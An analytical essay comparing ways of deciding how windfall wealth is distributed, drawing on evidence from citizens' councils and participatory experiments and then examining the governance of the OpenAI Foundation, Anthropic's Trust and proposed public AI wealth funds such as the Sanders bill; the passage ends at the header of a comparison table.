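Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress to a chemical and pharmaceutical fortune, objected to paying no tax on her inheritance. Austria had abolished its inheritance tax in 2008. In January 2024 she announced that 50 residents of Austria, chosen by lottery, would give away €25 million, the bulk of her wealth. She moved the money into a trust account before the group met and promised not to intervene.

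The interior ministry supplied 10,000 random addresses from the national register of residents aged 16 and over, and the organisers wrote to all of them. *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats* (Haselmayer, 2024) reports that 1,424 people registered, or 14.2%, when the organisers had expected about 5%. The volunteers were not representative of the population. University graduates registered at 2.27 times their share of the population, and people with only compulsory schooling at 0.38 times theirs. People born in Turkey or the former Yugoslavia registered at a third of their share, and people who thought Austria's wealth was fairly distributed registered at about half of theirs.

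A second lottery corrected for this by balancing the council on nine characteristics, including income, education, birthplace and opinion about the distribution of wealth. On average, a group's share of the council differed from its share of the population by 1.5 percentage points, although people with only compulsory schooling still had two seats too few.

Members met in Salzburg for six weekends between March and June. They received €1,200 per weekend, compared with €100 at Austria's earlier citizens' assembly on climate, and the organisers also paid for travel, hotels, interpreters and childcare. One woman told interviewers that she signed up mainly because she loved Salzburg and the trip was free, and she became interested in the subject only later. A call for committed volunteers would have missed her, which is a reason to pay members well.

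The first two weekends were mostly expert lectures. Members then split into groups by subject, researched possible recipients and negotiated the sums. They could choose any recipient except political parties, profit-making ventures, and unconstitutional or hateful groups. In one group, two members pressed for a project that most of the others doubted or opposed, and after long discussions the group gave it a much smaller grant.

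Haselmayer and Schindler (2024), in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, surveyed the members before and after, and interviewed ten of them. Of the 39 who answered the final survey, 37 called the council a good or very good thing. Even if the other 11 members all disliked it, 74% of the council approved. However, about a fifth of those surveyed thought some members had too much influence. One interviewee said that the mood grew rougher as the decision on the money approached, and that members offered to trade votes for one another's projects. The council commissioned the study, but the researchers reported these complaints in some detail.

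The money went to 77 organisations, in grants from €40,000 to €1.6 million. Courthouse News' *Austrian heiress' 25 million euro giveaway finalized* lists the environment, education and affordable housing among their main concerns. TimesLIVE's *Austrian heiress gives wealth to social, climate and left-wing groups* (2024) notes that the recipients included prominent left-wing groups, so Engelhorn might have chosen much the same list herself. The council members' own views partly explain this, since about 70% of Austrians consider the distribution of wealth unjust and a representative council would lean that way too. But the organisers chose the lecturers, and about 40% of the members surveyed would at least partly have preferred other experts.

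The council also had no power over taxes, which Engelhorn cared about most. Haselmayer (2024), in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, points out that a privately run council has no link to the political system, though he adds that such a link would not guarantee that anyone acted on its recommendations. But unlike most citizens' assemblies, the council had the power to spend money.

For a windfall fund, the more important limitation is that the council represented the Austrian public and not the people who needed help. Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024) describes the beneficiaries as 80 projects from Austria. Even a perfect lottery of Austrian residents would not have given the farmer in Malawi a representative on the council.

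### Does a vote change which projects win?

With only one council, nobody can tell what a different process would have chosen. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, could compare two processes because he randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages between them. In 32 villages, representatives chose projects at meetings, as usual, and in the other 17, all adults could vote. The villages were applying for money from a national programme, financed by a World Bank loan, that built small roads, wells and irrigation systems. Each village proposed one general project and one that only women chose.

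In villages with an average population of 2,200, about 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials and other local leaders. An average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, voted in the ballots.

Yet the types of general projects were almost the same, with roads and bridges making up 59% of them in the voting villages and 61% in the others. The women's projects changed more. Voting moved them to poorer hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village, but also brought them closer to the type of project that village leaders preferred, usually a road.

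Olken suggests that this result may have occurred because poor women had little influence when each hamlet nominated its projects before the vote. They then had to choose between a second-best project nearby and a better one too far away to use, so they sensibly chose the nearby one. If he is right, letting poor people vote on a final list of projects helps them much less than also letting them decide what goes on the list.

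Leaders could also influence the vote by making deals. One village head had planned to steer a project to a hamlet whose support he needed for re-election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded a second hamlet to vote for the first one's project by promising to lobby later for a road in the second. Olken thinks men who regularly bargained with one another could make such deals, while the women, who rarely held power, could not. This might explain why voting moved only the women's projects to poorer places.

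These deals are a mild form of elite capture, in which local leaders steer a shared benefit towards themselves or their allies. In *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) compared 250 villages in Afghanistan, half of which chose projects by secret ballot and half at meetings convened by elected village councils. They found that the ballots reduced local elites' influence over both the type of project and its location. This result on elites is more reliable than the Indonesian one because the experiment had five times as many villages.

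Elite capture can occur without doing much harm. In a 2019 study of Indonesian welfare programmes, Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people with formal positions in village government, and their relatives, were more likely than their neighbours to receive some benefits. But the sums were small and many of these families were not much richer than other villagers, so ending the favouritism would have raised the welfare gains from the programmes by less than 1%. A fund handing out $600 at a time in places where $700 is a year's income would give local leaders much more reason to cheat.

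### Do people regard the result as fairer?

In Olken's experiment, voting raised satisfaction far more than it changed which projects were chosen. The share of people who said the chosen project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, the share who expected to benefit from it rose by 18, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or food rose by 17.

This was true even of the general projects, whose type had not changed. Controlling for a project's type and location, and for how well it matched a person's own preferences, made little difference. Both men and women were more satisfied with the general project, on which both had voted, but only women were more satisfied with the women's project, on which only women had voted. Approval of the village head and the president did not change, so the villagers had not simply become happier with government in general.

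These answers came from about five households per village, soon after the vote. Only 23 of the 98 proposals later received funding, and the study ended before anyone built anything, so it couldn't test whether people who said they would help with a project actually did. Still, the Indonesian result is probably not a fluke, because Beath and colleagues also found that voting improved villagers' views of local government and the local economy.

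A separate experiment found a trade-off between accuracy and acceptance. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) compared two ways of choosing poor households for a small cash payment in 640 Indonesian communities. In some, officials estimated each household's income from possessions such as its roof and motorbike. In others, residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. Judged by household spending, the officials' formula misclassified about 30% of households and the residents about 33%. But the residents' lists led to much higher satisfaction and far fewer complaints. Some of the residents' apparent errors reflected a different idea of poverty, which took into account, for example, whether a widow had children who could support her.

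The Indonesian votes gave the public a say and a sense that the result was fair, which are the two kinds of legitimacy that O'Keefe and colleagues want. They also show how a distributor could abuse the method by drawing up a list of options that suits itself and then using the vote to claim public approval. A ballot protects against this much better if voters can add options to it.

### Does it leave people better off?

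Neither voting experiment answers this well, since people can be satisfied with a project without earning more or having healthier children. In Sierra Leone, researchers followed villages for 11 years, long enough to see whether the projects lasted.

The programme there, called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), was a form of community-driven development, in which villages receive a grant and manage it themselves. Half of 236 communities, chosen at random, received about $5,000 each between 2005 and 2009, or roughly $100 per household. Each had to form a committee that included women and young men, and trained facilitators spent the equivalent of six months in each community. Villages built latrines, community centres and cement floors for drying crops. About half of them later received another $1,300.

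*Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) compared these communities with the other half, which got nothing. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much villages ordinarily differ from one another. An effect of 0.2 would move a village from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| Outcome | Effect in 2009 | Effect in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Project organisation, such as a committee and a bank account | 0.70 | 0.25 |
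| Local public goods, such as wells and latrines | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Economic activity, such as shops and goods for sale | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Local institutions, such as trust, inclusion and collective action | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The buildings lasted, but the habits of shared decision-making hardly took hold. Out of 12 standard facilities, villages in the programme had an average of 3.7 in working order in 2009 and 3.5 in 2016, about one more than other villages in both years. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the same programme, found no lasting effect on how villages made decisions or on the involvement of women and other marginalised groups. By 2016 there was a small gain in institutions overall, but no detectable gain in inclusion.

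The comparison villages received no money, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of participation from the effect of $5,000. Separating them would require a third group of villages in which officials spent the same sum. Casey and colleagues mention that nearly half the wells a European donor had built in Kenya stopped working within a decade, which is worse than the loss in Sierra Leone. Villagers may take better care of things they chose, but wells and drying floors in different countries are only loosely comparable.

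Brazil offers evidence on a much larger scale. In 1989 the city of Porto Alegre introduced participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how a city spends part of its budget. Residents met in their districts, ranked their needs and elected delegates, who negotiated the details with the city. A formula gave more money to districts with larger populations and worse services, so a district could not get more simply by bringing more people to the meetings. Hundreds of other cities later adopted some version of the process.

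In a 2014 paper on Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004, the economist Sónia Gonçalves found that those with participatory budgeting raised the share of their budgets spent on health and sanitation by two to three percentage points. Their infant mortality also fell by one or two more deaths per 1,000 infants than elsewhere, or about 5% to 10% of the 1990 level. In a 2014 study of large cities, Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler also reported an association between participatory budgeting and lower infant mortality, which was stronger where the process had lasted longer.

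Participatory budgeting could plausibly reduce infant deaths by funding sewers and clean water, which prevent fatal diarrhoea. But cities chose whether to adopt it, and many that did had mayors from the left-wing Workers' Party, who might have spent more on poor districts anyway. Researchers can adjust for the mayor's party, but not for everything that made voters choose that mayor. An earlier study by Carew Boulding and Wampler found higher social spending but little evidence of better wellbeing. Participatory budgeting probably changed spending and saved some lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

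A mayor can also end the process. Porto Alegre itself suspended it in 2017.

### Who pays for participation?

Taking part requires time, which poor people are least able to spare. In Indonesian villages, attending a meeting took about three hours, while voting took ten minutes. Across all participants, a meeting took about 144 hours and a ballot about 135, but voting took each person so little time that almost everyone could take part.

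Several features of the ballot helped people take part. Each hamlet had a polling station or was a short walk from one, and the ballot papers had a picture of each project for people who could not read. Women also had a separate vote. The Austrian council offered its members pay, childcare and interpreters to help them take part. In a survey, 50% of members with below-average incomes said the payment had mattered to them, compared with 40% of the rest, but the survey covered fewer than 50 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

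Teaching people to run a shared project costs much more than holding a vote. GoBifo's first phase cost about $2 million, of which about $590,000 (roughly 30%) went to 118 villages as grants. Most of the rest presumably paid for facilitators, training and transport. The second phase cost nearly $3 million, mostly because the project kept its staff for years, but it paid out only about $78,000 in grants. If the programme had given each village $50,000 instead of $5,000, the same overheads would have looked far more reasonable.

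Participation is also a poor substitute for an audit. In an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, published in 2007, Olken measured how much money went missing from road projects by digging up road samples and estimating what the roads should have cost. Telling villages that government auditors would certainly come reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. The invitations reduced theft of wages, which villagers noticed because the wages were theirs, but not theft of materials, which each person had less to gain from complaining about. A windfall fund that relied on recipients to catch corruption would probably miss much of it.

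### Would experts or plain cash do more good?

In 2016, local councils in Sierra Leone held a competition for 20 infrastructure grants of $2,500 each. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues used this competition to compare expertise with participation in villages they had already been following (*Skill versus Voice in Local Development*, 2021). Residents nominated people who might be good at managing a project, and the researchers gave the nominees a written test. In randomly chosen villages, the researchers publicly encouraged the community to let the highest scorers prepare the application. In the other villages, the traditional leaders usually kept control. The councillors who judged the applications did not know which village had sent them.

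Putting skilled residents in charge clearly improved the proposals and the chance of winning, and practical training helped further. Villages that had been through GoBifo did no better than other villages, although that programme cost at least ten times as much as the test and the encouragement. In an earlier version of the paper, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2019) estimated the average gain from delegation at one standard deviation, five times the effect that would move a median village to the 58th percentile.

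This is good evidence for giving technical work to people who can do it, but weaker evidence for letting experts choose the aims. The competition rewarded a clear three-page proposal and a sound budget, so a well-written proposal for the wrong building would still score well. The "experts" were also local people whom their neighbours had nominated, so the result may not apply to outside specialists, who would know more about subjects such as malaria but less about local conditions such as which path floods in the rainy season.

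Experts can also disagree widely about what works. Before analysing the 2016 data, Casey and colleagues asked 126 academics, officials and students to predict GoBifo's long-run effects. The average forecast for infrastructure was 0.22 standard deviations, close to the 0.20 they later found, but individual answers ranged from zero to 0.5. Officials in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of about 0.25, nearly four times what the study found. A windfall board of three or four experts could easily have forecast far too high or too low.

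Participatory grants are harder to justify when the alternative is cash, and the evidence for cash has recently become stronger. In western Kenya, Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households across 653 villages. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, neighbours who received nothing also benefited, and there was very little inflation. In 2025 Michael Walker and colleagues reported that the payments had cut infant deaths by nearly half. In 2024 the charity evaluator GiveWell had already raised its estimate of the good that cash does to three or four times its previous figure, though it still rated its top health charities more highly.

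That fall in infant deaths is far larger than the 5% to 10% fall in Brazil, but the two policies, which a city can combine, are hard to compare. Many of the Kenyan families received more than a year's income, while participatory budgeting mostly redirected money that cities were going to spend anyway.

Cash also gives each recipient a very strong say, since she decides how to spend every dollar without having to persuade a committee. But she can't influence how much she gets or who else gets any, and she can't buy a road by herself. Nobody tested whether villagers would have been better off receiving GoBifo's $100 per household as cash, which they might have spent on school fees or a goat. Cash seems better for things families buy for themselves, and a village vote for things they have to share. A fund that gave everyone cash would still need a way to decide how much to hold back for shared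 goods such as wells.

### From a village to the world

The Indonesian villagers chose from a short list of projects, all within a couple of kilometres. They could see the broken road and would know if nobody repaired it. In a worldwide ballot, the farmer in Malawi would have to compare clinics in Bolivia with irrigation in Nepal, and she'd have no practical way to check on either.

Local rivalry would probably grow as well. Almost everyone Olken interviewed would have preferred a second-best project in their own hamlet to their favourite one elsewhere in the village. If voters treated countries the way villagers treated hamlets, a global vote on projects would mostly be a contest between countries. The village meetings gave each hamlet equal voting power, as the UN General Assembly does for states, while the ballots gave each person one vote. The ballots moved the general projects towards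 smaller hamlets, although Olken had expected them to favour large ones. He suggests that large hamlets tried to win alone while small ones formed alliances. Only 17 villages held ballots, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that India, as the most populous country, would win every global vote.

Running many small councils would keep decisions local. The Austrian council gave away €25 million, or about $26.8 million. Distributing the $488 billion from the Clause's worked example in sums of that size would take about 18,000 councils with some 910,000 members in total. Paying the members at the Austrian rate would cost around $7 billion, or 1.4% of the money, not counting interpreters or hotels. That is affordable, and members would cost less in poorer countries. Finding 18,000 honest organising teams would be harder, especially in countries whose governments would want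 to choose the members.

A fund could still divide the money among regions by a fixed rule and let people in each place vote on local projects. The experiments support local votes fairly well, since villagers have shown that they can choose sensibly between a well and a road. They provide almost no evidence on how to divide money among regions, because in every experiment somebody else had already decided how much money there was and which communities could have it. Nobody has tested whether people in Malawi and India would accept the result of a vote on how to divide the money between the two countries.

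## Who decides over AI wealth set aside, or proposed, for the public?

For the wealth that AI companies have set aside so far, a few boards and founders decide how much to give away and who gets it. A public fund would move those decisions to Congress. Five questions help to compare the arrangements: who appoints the decision-makers, who holds reserved seats, who is only consulted, who can change the rules, and who is left out.

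### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a company to raise money. A restructuring completed in October 2025 made the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the company and rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued these interests at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

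In the same year the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation started the year with only about $14 million on hand and its wealth is in shares. Its giving has since grown. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million. Those commitments equal only 0.6% of the 2025 valuation. As a public charity, the Foundation is not subject to the rule that generally requires American private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here.

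If the Foundation spent even 3% of that valuation each year, it would give away about $5 billion, more than the Global Fund has raised per year for its current cycle. The Global Fund gives half of its board seats to implementers, but the Foundation reserves none for the people its grants serve.

The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. They also appoint and can remove the company's directors, so the Foundation remained in control after the restructuring (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). But at the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board.

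Even a Foundation director with no post at the company has a conflict of interest. If a safety problem delayed a product and the company lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation's equity would fall by about $14 billion, more than 300 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, set conditions before allowing the restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware required the Foundation to keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including that committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board. It must also give Jennings advance notice of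 major governance changes. Rob Bonta of California secured commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

These are useful protections against a company that might abandon its mission, but they do little to give more people a say in grants. On a board of nine, two outside directors would leave seven who could also serve the company. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board. He knows a great deal about the risks of AI, but he was not chosen to represent grant recipients.

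### What OpenAI did with the advice it asked for

OpenAI did consult charities and community groups. In April 2025 it appointed a Nonprofit Commission to advise it on its charitable work. The commission's four advisers included the farm-labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of a large Californian health foundation. OpenAI says they heard from more than 500 nonprofit leaders and community experts, who represented over seven million Americans. "Represented" is a generous description, since people who belong to a food bank or a union have not usually authorised its director to speak for them about AI.

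In July 2025, the commission recommended that the nonprofit keep its authority over the company and receive substantial resources soon. It also wanted the nonprofit to work on economic opportunity and AI literacy, and to become an organisation that everyday people could reach and help govern.

OpenAI had already announced in May, after discussions with the two attorneys general, that the nonprofit would stay in control, so the commission deserves little credit for that. The clearest result of its work was a $50 million fund for community organisations, which OpenAI launched within days of the report, in line with the advice to give money away. OpenAI mostly didn't follow the advice to share control, as the sponsor of a consultation is free to do, and its restructuring that autumn reserved no board seats for everyday people.

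The second round of that fund, the People-First AI Fund, went to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the Foundation used lessons from the 2025 round and feedback from communities to choose three priorities: support services such as legal aid and housing, arts and culture, and local journalism. Nonprofits then applied, and the Foundation announced the winners, which received an average of about $307,000 each. The feedback gave communities some influence over the priorities, but they had no vote on the winners like the one FRIDA gives its applicants.

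Winners have more freedom than most grant recipients because the money is unrestricted and they may use any company's AI or none. Some plan to give other people a say too. For example, tenants and organisers are shaping the work of JustFix, a New York housing group that is exploring tools to help tenants deal with eviction.

All 163 winners are based in the United States, although the Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its other programmes reach beyond the United States, and one involves AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. The farmer in Malawi might one day get a useful forecast from it, but she would have had no say in whether the money went to forecasts or a well.

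Critics doubt that the Foundation is independent. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He likened the nonprofit to a corporate foundation. OpenAI replies that the Foundation has the legal power to replace the company's directors and that its resources grow with the company. A spokesperson said in December 2026 that the Foundation would use its shareholding for the mission. The Foundation does have that legal power, but Weissman's argument is stronger as long as most of the people who hold that power also sit on the company's board.

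OpenAI has also made criticizing it riskier. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its plans, saying they wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was backing the groups. A charity that saw this and hopes for a grant may well be less frank the next time OpenAI asks for its views.

### Anthropic's Trust chooses directors, not grants

Anthropic has no controlling foundation. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust owns one special share, which it uses to elect four of the company's seven directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains that the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, and that the agreement governing the Trust is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*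 (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that the Trust can stop some company decisions.

The trustees' votes for directors do not let them decide who gets money. If they wanted Anthropic to pay for malaria nets, they could elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors could press the executives to act. This may waste talent, because past trustees include Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, who have each run a global health charity and probably know more about helping the farmer than almost anyone at an AI company.

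Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its founders considerable power alongside the Trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust still elects most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Ordinary investors can buy a share of the profits but get very little control.

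These votes could affect distribution too, because Anthropic's promised public benefit fund needs stockholders' approval. If that means an ordinary vote under the new structure, seven people could approve or reject the fund by themselves. At 5% of the shares, the fund's stake would be worth $50 billion for every trillion dollars of Anthropic's value.

Anthropic's listing itself gave nothing to the public. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), and that money belongs to the company. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most valuable public benefit corporation. That status requires its directors to consider the public, but not to give the public any particular share of the profits. ABC News'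 *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the listing documents leave the company "wiggle room" on its promise to put humanity's benefit first.

### Founders' promises to give

Anthropic's founders have promised a much larger share than the company has. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to match their donations. Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their money, in 2024.

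The listing makes the pledges at Anthropic easier to keep, because the shares now have a public price and plenty of buyers, but it does not change who decides where the money goes. A founder with $10 billion who kept the pledge would give away $8 billion, 160 times the People-First AI Fund's 2026 grants, and could choose every recipient alone.

The argument from ownership supports this, since the money belongs to the founder. The people who receive it have no say in the decision unless the founder invites them, as Marlene Engelhorn invited 50 Austrians. A founder could give the same instruction to a lottery-chosen council without waiting for a Windfall Clause or an act of Congress. That would be a simple way to test whether such a council could handle billions.

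### OpenAI's proposal for a public fund

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth from AI. Semafor reports that Altman had in mind a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a dividend from oil wealth, and Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. The companies would donate shares, and the returns would go directly to citizens.

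Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI might give the government between 1% and 5% of its equity, and that talks with the White House began more than a year earlier. By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

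Altman proposed a larger contribution in 2021. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) describes his plan for an "American Equity Fund", to which companies above a certain size would give shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. After two years, a company whose value stayed the same would have given as much as it would in a single 5% gift.

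Suppose the leading companies were together worth $3 trillion. A 5% gift would put $150 billion in the fund. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would distribute $7.5 billion, or about $22 for each of 345 million Americans. That is too little to replace anyone's wages, so the plan would work as insurance only if the companies became many times more valuable.

Governance is the least developed part of the idea. OpenAI's paper left policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to start the fund, which would give the companies, as donors, a say in its terms. President Trump discussed government stakes with the industry, but as of July 2026 nobody had published any details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). There is no appointment process or list of seats to examine yet.

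The administration's record suggests what could happen without one. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* counts more than a dozen companies in which it has taken direct stakes, some by converting loans into shares. A stake that officials negotiate this way need not come with a board or a payment to anybody.

People disagree about why the companies are making these offers. Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's success. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions other possibilities, such as winning favour with Trump or securing government contracts. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

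The motive for the gift matters less than the incentive it would create. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a government with shares gains financially when the companies grow. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. Regulators might hesitate to adopt a rule that would lower the stake's value, and a firm might decide that this hesitation is worth 5% of its equity. A government whose fund held shares across the whole economy would have much less reason to protect AI firms in particular.

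### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics to issue the government enough new shares to give it 50% of their equity, ten times what Altman suggested. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the government, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%.

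The companies would have to hand over the same proportion of every class of shares. Read literally, that requirement includes Anthropic's special shares, so Anthropic would have to issue a second copy of the Trust's single share. The Trust would then have to agree with the government on four directors.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the government's votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, but only from lists that congressional leaders supplied. Under the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the seats would be as follows:

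| Seat | Who would supply the list of names |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labour interests | Senate majority leader |
| Management of a public or institutional fund | Speaker of the House |
| Development, deployment or governance of AI | Senate majority leader |
| Privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

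The leaders would have to consult the chair and the most senior minority member of a relevant committee about the five specialist seats, but they would not have to consult anyone about the commission's chair and vice-chair. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to the same party, but a president could fill the other three seats with independents who usually agreed with those four.

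The bill would open the seat for AI expertise to anyone with experience in developing or deploying AI, although Sanders's summary of the bill, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the holder as an expert in AI safety. A former head of sales at an AI company might qualify, but she would have to sell her shares and wait two years after leaving the company. The labour seat is similarly open. Its holder would "represent" labour interests, but neither unions nor the office worker in Ohio would choose her.

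Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Courts might not uphold this protection, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several independent agencies while lawsuits over similar protections continued.

The commission's main job would be to influence the companies. It would place as many directors as it could on each company's board, and those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of profits. It would publish its votes every quarter. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders.

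Congress, not the commission, would decide who gets the money. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, for direct payments and for goods such as health care, education and housing. Congress would choose the mix and could spend nothing. The commission members representing labour and privacy would therefore have a say in how AI companies behave, but not in how the gains are divided.

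### Would there be $1,000 for everyone?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office expects the fund to start with $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. The fund would have to raise this without selling its shares, which would be difficult. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, and that he acknowledged many AI firms are not yet profitable.

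If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their market value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, enough for about $200 per person. Reaching $1,000 per person would take dividends of 5%, which fast-growing companies rarely pay because they want to reinvest the money. The commission could use its votes to demand bigger dividends, but that would slow the companies' growth. It is also supposed to prevent harmful uses of AI, many of which would be profitable.

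The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* calls it strange that Sanders expects $7 trillion while also sponsoring a moratorium on new data centres. The criticism is fair about the money, because if the moratorium halved the companies' value, it would also halve the payout. But Sanders also wants the public to be able to refuse AI developments that would hurt them, and has said that Altman's proposal does not go far enough on this. A person who lost her job to AI might reasonably prefer a veto over the next product to $1,000 a year.

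Other critics object to the commission itself. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* emphasises the power seven people would have. American Action Forum worries that companies would use their government directors to win contracts or keep out new competitors. It also argues that directors with the same goals at every company would tend to vote alike, even though the bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors. This seems to me the most serious practical objection, because competing companies with the same half-owner have less reason to undercut one another, even with that ban.

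*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that public stakes have civic benefits that critics overlook. This argument would be stronger for a fund whose owners had some direct role in running it. Under the Sanders bill, citizens could read about the commission's votes every three months, but they could influence those votes only through the president and Congress.

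### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor and no action after June 18, when the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. The Congressional Research Service says the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional if it became law.

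The nearest alternatives in Congress would study the problem rather than create a fund. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds have proposed an Economy of the Future Commission to recommend laws on the economic effects of AI. FedScoop reports that it would include ten members of Congress. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would appoint three each, and the minority leaders two each. The minority party would choose four of these ten members, which gives it more say than a right to be consulted about a list.

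A House bill, H.R. 3116, would set up a commission to study a national sovereign wealth fund, which would not have to be tied to AI. According to Congress Docket's *Commission on exploring the creation of a sovereign wealth fund*, 15 of its 25 members would come from the Federal Reserve and other federal bodies, and the other ten would be academics or experts. That membership is better suited to working out how such a fund should invest than to deciding who should benefit, since no seat is set aside for workers or the public.

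### What do Americans want?

Requiring AI firms to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund is more popular than the bill's prospects suggest. Diamant reports that in a June 2026 survey by the research firm Verasight, nearly seven in ten Americans supported the idea, and 64% did when told that Sanders backed it.

The wording probably raised support, because a proposal to transfer stock from "AI firms" to a "public fund" sounds like a gain for the public at somebody else's expense. Respondents might have been less keen if they had also considered that their own pension funds own some of those shares, or that a government commission would vote half of them. Support fell only slightly after Sanders was mentioned, which suggests that it does not depend on party loyalty alone.

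In the same survey, 89% also favoured making companies disclose their internal safety tests, and 81% favoured letting the government block systems it considered too risky. Diamant reports no results on who should run a public fund or whether anyone outside the United States should receive money from it.

### The arrangements side by side

| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's public benefit fund | OpenAI's proposed public fund | Sanders bill |
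|---|---|---|---|---|
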